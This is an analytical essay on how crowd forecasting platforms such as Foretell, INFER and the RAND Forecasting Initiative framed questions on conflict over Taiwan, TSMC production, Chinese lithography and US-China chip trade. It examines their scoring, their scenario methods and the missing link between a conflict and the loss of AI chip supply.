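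A 24-hour stoppage is a crude measure of lost supply. The staff had cited research suggesting that even a short disruption at a Taiwanese fab could affect the supply chain for a long time, but the earthquake stoppage had little effect. Chen and Lin (2024) reported in *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* that TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. Wei promised to make up the lost production within the quarter. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Latest Statement Indicates Equipment Largely Recovered, Revenue Forecast Unchanged* (2024) reported that the company also kept its forecast that revenue would grow by a low-to-mid-twenties percentage that year.

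In a blockade, by contrast, the fabs might keep running for a time while finished chips piled up in warehouses, and the answer would have stayed "no" although customers were receiving nothing. INFER also combined earthquakes, viruses and missiles in one probability, so a policymaker who saw it rise could not have told whether forecasters were more worried about China.

### Experts and a crowd on Chinese lithography

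Under RAND, the staff asked other questions about chips. An older list of live questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative includes one on the Americas' share of world chip revenue in 2024 and another on whether Nvidia, a major TSMC customer, would be the world's most valuable company at the end of May 2025. On the Nvidia question, 98 forecasters put the chance at 11%. A crisis over Taiwan could have affected either answer, but so could many other things.

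RAND's researchers were more interested in whether China could make advanced chips itself. The main obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercial ones. Without EUV machines, China cannot effectively make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, while TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips, according to AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can reach 7 nanometres if they print a layer in several passes.

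In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative published two questions developed with Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND:

- Will a Chinese organisation produce DUV machines that can process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026?
- Will one produce or sell EUV machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030?

Forecasters had until 30 November 2024 to answer. The staff decided not to score either question because the people who requested them wanted a longer horizon, so neither is in the archive.

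RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The two groups named similar factors and the experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same title. RAND recommended that future studies keep collecting data and train their forecasters.

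The experts' lead can be based on only one outcome, because the 2030 deadline was still more than three years away. When a single event fails to happen, the most accurate group is the one that gave it the lowest probability, so a panel that consistently underestimated China would also have led. The experts also differed from the crowd in their knowledge and their method, so the result can't show which helped.

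China seems to have narrowly missed the 2026 deadline. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun making immersion DUV machines, the type in RAND's first question. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* dates the news to late July 2026 and puts planned output at about five machines that year and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. Analysts quoted on the stock exchange site Euronext cautioned that making a handful of machines does not mean they are fit for high-volume manufacturing. A Chinese chipmaker was reportedly testing a DUV machine as early as September 2025, so the answer depended on what "capable of high-volume manufacturing" meant.

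AI Futures Project and The Substrate say RAND's crowd forecasts are useful but are sensitive to wording and give little detailed reasoning. They worked from ASML's history instead, using two methods. The first adds the time the whole industry took to reach a milestone to the date China started. For DUV, the industry took 30 years to get from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. China founded its main lithography company in 2002, so this method gives 2032. The second method matches China's best machine to its nearest ASML equivalent. They judged China's 2025 DUV prototype to be similar to ASML's 2007 machines, which were 8 to 11 years from the same milestone.

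| Milestone in China | By industry history | By nearest ASML machine |
|---|---|---|
| DUV in large-scale 7-nanometre production | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV in large-scale 5-nanometre production | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are based almost entirely on one company's experience. China could be faster because it can copy ASML's design, hire its engineers or steal its secrets, or slower because its suppliers are weaker. The milestones are also much more demanding than RAND's, since they require chipmakers to use the machines at scale. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but they were not used in commercial production until 2019. RAND's 2030 question could therefore resolve as "yes" many years before China could replace the advanced chips that TSMC makes.

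## How the questions linked conflict over Taiwan to chips and AI

Policymakers care about the chance of a landing on Pratas, or of a one-day stoppage at a fab, mainly as evidence about larger questions. CSET had a method for connecting small questions to large ones, and it used questions about Taiwan in two of its projects. Neither project covered how a war would affect the supply of chips.

### From scenarios to metric questions

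The software can score only precise questions, while policymakers tend to ask broad ones, such as how bad relations between the United States and China will get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had proposed asking clusters of short-term questions that together bear on a broad one. Page and colleagues turned a simplified version of this into five steps:

1. Write scenarios for the world three to seven years ahead, and list the trends that would lead to each. CSET called these trends predictors.
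2. Choose one or more measurable quantities, or metrics, for each predictor.
3. Collect the past values of each metric and ask the crowd to forecast the next ones.
4. Compare the crowd's forecast with a projection from the past values alone. The gap is the "trend departure".
5. Combine the departures to see which scenario looks nearer.

CSET's first scenarios varied the level of US-China tension and the fortunes of the AI industry. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fell and AI boomed. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", both rose. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rose while the economy deteriorated, and AI companies came to rely on defence money. CSET dropped the fourth combination as unlikely.

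Trade shows how the last two steps worked. The crowd expected the two countries to trade $505 billion of goods in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. To compare this with metrics in other units, CSET divided it by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion:

142 / 156 ≈ 0.9

The other metrics for rising tension were a fall in US visas for Chinese people of exceptional ability (1.1), worsening American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). The simple average of the four is 0.6. Page and colleagues noted that giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the average to 0.8, but they did not argue for either set of weights. They also chose not to calculate a figure for each scenario, because that would magnify any mistakes in choosing the metrics. They judged that the two high-tension scenarios were close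 to each other and well ahead of the third.

In March 2021 CSET reported encouraging results from the first 16 metrics to resolve, on which the crowd seemed able to foresee departures from trend. But trade in 2021 came to more than $650 billion, close to the projection, so the departure of 0.9 that the crowd had forecast was a false alarm.

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell's staff labelled the 2020 invasion question a metric for more than one scenario, but the scenarios' names are now missing from the archive. "Domestic & Securitized" was probably one of them, because the Initiative's *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* included conflicts in the South China Sea and an almost complete economic split in that scenario.

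The invasion forecast is missing from CSET's published results, though, and the method probably couldn't have used it. A trend departure requires a series of past values, which doesn't exist for invasions of Taiwan. Page and Aiken (2021), in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, admitted the same difficulty with their measures of Chinese aggression, most of which were yes/no questions. A 5% chance of invasion might have been the most important number on the site for a policymaker worried about tension, but it couldn't change the tension score.

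### Pratas and the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley

Page and Aiken introduced CSET's second project, an "issue campaign" on whether the US Defense Department's relationship with American technology companies would improve. CSET surveyed 17 people from the department, industry and universities. It asked interviewees to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to explain why. CSET used the answers to draw up two measures of the relationship (contracts and access to skilled staff), six factors that might change it and 19 metrics.

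This is how the outlying islands came in. Of those surveyed, 82% thought that more Chinese military aggression would improve the relationship and nobody thought it would do harm, so CSET ranked it as the most important factor. It did not spell out why. Presumably a visible threat would make companies, and the employees who had protested against military work, more willing to help. The seizure of an island was one of four metrics for aggression. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, compared the survey's answers with the crowd's forecasts in November 2021:

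| Metric | People surveyed | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| China fires on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea within six months | 24% | 15% |
| China seizes an outlying island within six months | 16% | 8% |
| China attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan within six months | 9% | 9% |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft in 2023 | 595 | 599 |

Page gave the four metrics no weights, so a war with India and a change in the number of Japanese scrambles counted about equally. The crowd's forecasts were lower on two metrics and about level on the others, so Page concluded that the crowd expected less aggression, which was bad news for the relationship.

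CSET expected people who thought relations would improve to give a higher chance of a seizure of the islands, since they believed aggression helps relations. Instead, they gave 13%, while the rest gave 21%. With ten people in one group and seven in the other, this difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that views about Taiwan lay behind the disagreement.

Page also described the crowd forecast as the average of all forecasts, which supports the earlier guess that the 6% on the 2021 island question was a simple mean.

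The campaign's metrics included highly cited AI papers and the Defense Department's funding of AI research. It linked Taiwan to AI through American politics, since a Chinese landing on Pratas might persuade engineers to work for the Pentagon. The engineers' access to chips was not one of the six factors.

### The US–China chip cluster

A separate group of questions covered chips. In December 2020 CSET described four futures for the industry, depending on whether China kept its access to foreign chips and to the foreign machines that make them. If it kept both, it would gradually replace imports with its own production. If it lost both, the world's chip supply chains would split in two. Seven metrics tracked the two kinds of access.

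| Question | Forecasters | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of five leading Chinese chipmakers come under new US export controls in 2021 | 88 | None 64%, one 21%, two or more 15% | None |
| China's share of 2021 revenue at the top five equipment makers | 63 | 44% on the range from 25 to 30% | In that range |
| US chip exports to China in 2022 | 72 | 71% on $8.5–10 billion | In that range |

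These questions tested the crowd better than the military ones did because several answers were plausible. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020), forecasting stopped nine months before the year ended. The crowd's Brier score works out at about 0.20, while giving the three answers equal chances would have scored 0.67. On its *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), the crowd scored about 0.43, compared with 0.80 for equal chances. Forecasters had less to predict on its *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor* (2021) because it closed after the year was over.

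Correct forecasts for 2021 gave little indication of what came next. The first US controls aimed at China's chip industry as a whole took effect in October 2022, according to Creemers in *What does the US-China rivalry mean for the semiconductor industry?* The revenue metric then became misleading, because Chinese chipmakers could still buy older kinds of machine in large numbers, so a high share of revenue from China did not mean that China had access to the best ones. Applied Materials, one of the five equipment makers, got 45% of its revenue from China in early 2024, more than a year after the controls began, and 31% a year later, Fortune (2025) reported.

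Taiwan appears in the four futures only as one of the places where China buys advanced chips. All four are about China's access to these chips, and in each one governments control that access through trade policy. CSET had no scenario for a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off American buyers as well.

### What the staff wrote about chips and AI

The drafters began to connect conflict with chips in 2023. They mentioned neither chips nor AI in the background to the 2020 invasion question or, apart from a link to the Silicon Valley campaign, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied feature in the South China* (2022). On the RAND Forecasting Initiative page for the main-island question, INFER's staff warned that a blockade or invasion would threaten the global chip supply chain, because Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced manufacturing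 capacity. They repeated the figure in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any TSMC fab in Taiwan be shut down for at least* (2023) and listed cars, computers and medical equipment among the products at risk. They did not mention AI in either question, although ChatGPT had been out for five months. The staff explicitly connected chips with AI in 2024, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative presented its two questions on Chinese lithography as a way to help keep the US lead in AI.

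INFER's staff credited the 92% to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, but gave no year. The figure matches an estimate the association published with Boston Consulting Group in April 2021. That estimate was for 2019 and covered capacity to make processors and other logic chips at processes below 10 nanometres. South Korea held the other 8%. The figure was therefore four years old when forecasters read it, and it covered a broad class of chips, including those in phones. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) described production of the highest-end chips as almost entirely in Taiwan but gave no percentage.

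Taiwan's share of wafer production has probably fallen since then. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that the fab had produced its first wafer for Blackwell AI chips. TSMC introduces newer processes in Taiwan and brings them to Arizona years later.

A wafer from Arizona is not yet a finished AI chip. The processor has to go into a single package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from South Korea. TSMC did most of this advanced packaging in Taiwan, and when Nvidia made its announcement, Arizona had no plant that could do it at scale. The scarcer step sets the limit:

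finished chips without Taiwan ≤ the smaller of (wafers made elsewhere, packaging done elsewhere)

If Arizona could supply 15% of the wafers but plants outside Taiwan could package only 5% of the chips, a blockade would leave buyers with 5% of the chips. The 92% figure therefore exaggerates AI chips' dependence on Taiwan because it is out of date, but also understates it because it leaves out packaging. New packaging plants in the United States would reduce the risk in 2026 more than another fab would.

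### The missing factor

A forecast of an attack is only half of what a buyer of AI chips needs:

risk to supply from conflict = chance of conflict × chance of losing supply if it comes

Here, "losing supply" means that shipments of AI chips from Taiwan fall by at least half for three months. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd's last available forecast of an attack was 1% for a six-month period. The values below for the second factor are assumptions, and the last column treats both factors as constant.

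| Kind of conflict | Assumed chance of losing supply | Risk over six months | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile strike, or a blockade that fails within weeks | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| A blockade of uncertain length | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |
| A full invasion | 95% | 0.95% | 17% |

The risk in the bottom row is more than nine times the risk in the top row, so uncertainty about the second factor matters about as much as uncertainty about whether the chance of an attack is 0.3% or 3%. A "yes" on RAND's question covered all these kinds of conflict, so forecasters who agreed on 1% may have had very different wars in mind.

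Analysts do distinguish them. In a scenario from the German Marshall Fund (2026), the PLA tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, but American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident, so chip shipments might hardly be interrupted. At the other extreme, Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, told Lawfare that nobody can quickly rebuild supply chains that depend on so much local expertise. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* found that forecasts universally rated an invasion as less likely than a blockade, which points towards the middle row. But it also predicted that any conflict would severely disrupt supply chains. Even in the worst case, AI chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep working, so the loss would be in new computing power.

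None of the Taiwan questions described here asked forecasters for the second factor, and no usable conditional forecast of it has been found elsewhere. The closest is Metaculus' *Taiwan Semiconductor Wafers Lost To Attack*, which was conditional on China blacklisting five American companies. Two forecasters gave a 5% chance of losing wafers to an attack if China did so and 4% if it did not. Their answers concern whether a blacklist is a sign of war rather than the second factor.

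The fab-shutdown question can't fill the gap either. INFER opened it on the same day as the main-island question, 20 April 2023, and counted a military attack as one of the possible causes. The chance of a shutdown by the end of March 2024 was therefore at least the chance of an attack in the first six months multiplied by the chance that such an attack would close a fab. If those chances were 1% and 50%, the minimum would be 0.5%. The archive shows the crowd's early shutdown forecasts only as a line on a chart, but past stoppages from other causes suggested a figure far above that minimum.

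By the last day, the crowd's forecasts were 0% for a shutdown and 1% for an attack. These were compatible because the shutdown question had only hours left, while the attack forecast covered the next six months. Spread evenly over 183 days, a 1% risk is about 0.005% a day. However, a shutdown had so many other possible causes that almost any attack forecast would have been compatible with the shutdown forecast.

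### Separate indicators or conditional questions

Asking about attacks and factories separately makes sense because staff can settle each question from news reports, and policymakers can combine the forecasts with their own estimate of how the two are connected. Page also valued a dated record of what people expected, since it makes surprises harder to explain away.

The drawback is that nobody tests the connection, which may be the part policymakers disagree about most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of the US intelligence community's earlier forecasting tournaments, whose organisers favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were relevant to policy. It names the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a possible host for a better programme. In the Silicon Valley campaign, CSET did survey people about the causal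 step, but it asked for the direction and strength of an effect, not a probability.

Page wanted to add conditional forecasts, which Foretell had already tried. In 2020 it asked what share of one type of visa would go to Chinese nationals if Trump won the election, and what share if Biden won. One of those conditions was almost certain to be met. A question that begins "if China attacks Taiwan" is much harder to score. If the chance of an attack within six months is 1%, the staff would have to void a six-month question about 99 times in 100, so forecasters would have little reason to work on it.

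Conditions that occur more often would have avoided this. INFER could have asked whether TSMC's revenue, which the company publishes every month, would fall by a tenth if the PLA held another exercise on the scale of the one in August 2022. China held several large drills in the following years, so the staff could have scored some of the answers. They would have learned little about an invasion, but they could have seen whether forecasters understood how pressure on Taiwan's ports affects chip deliveries.
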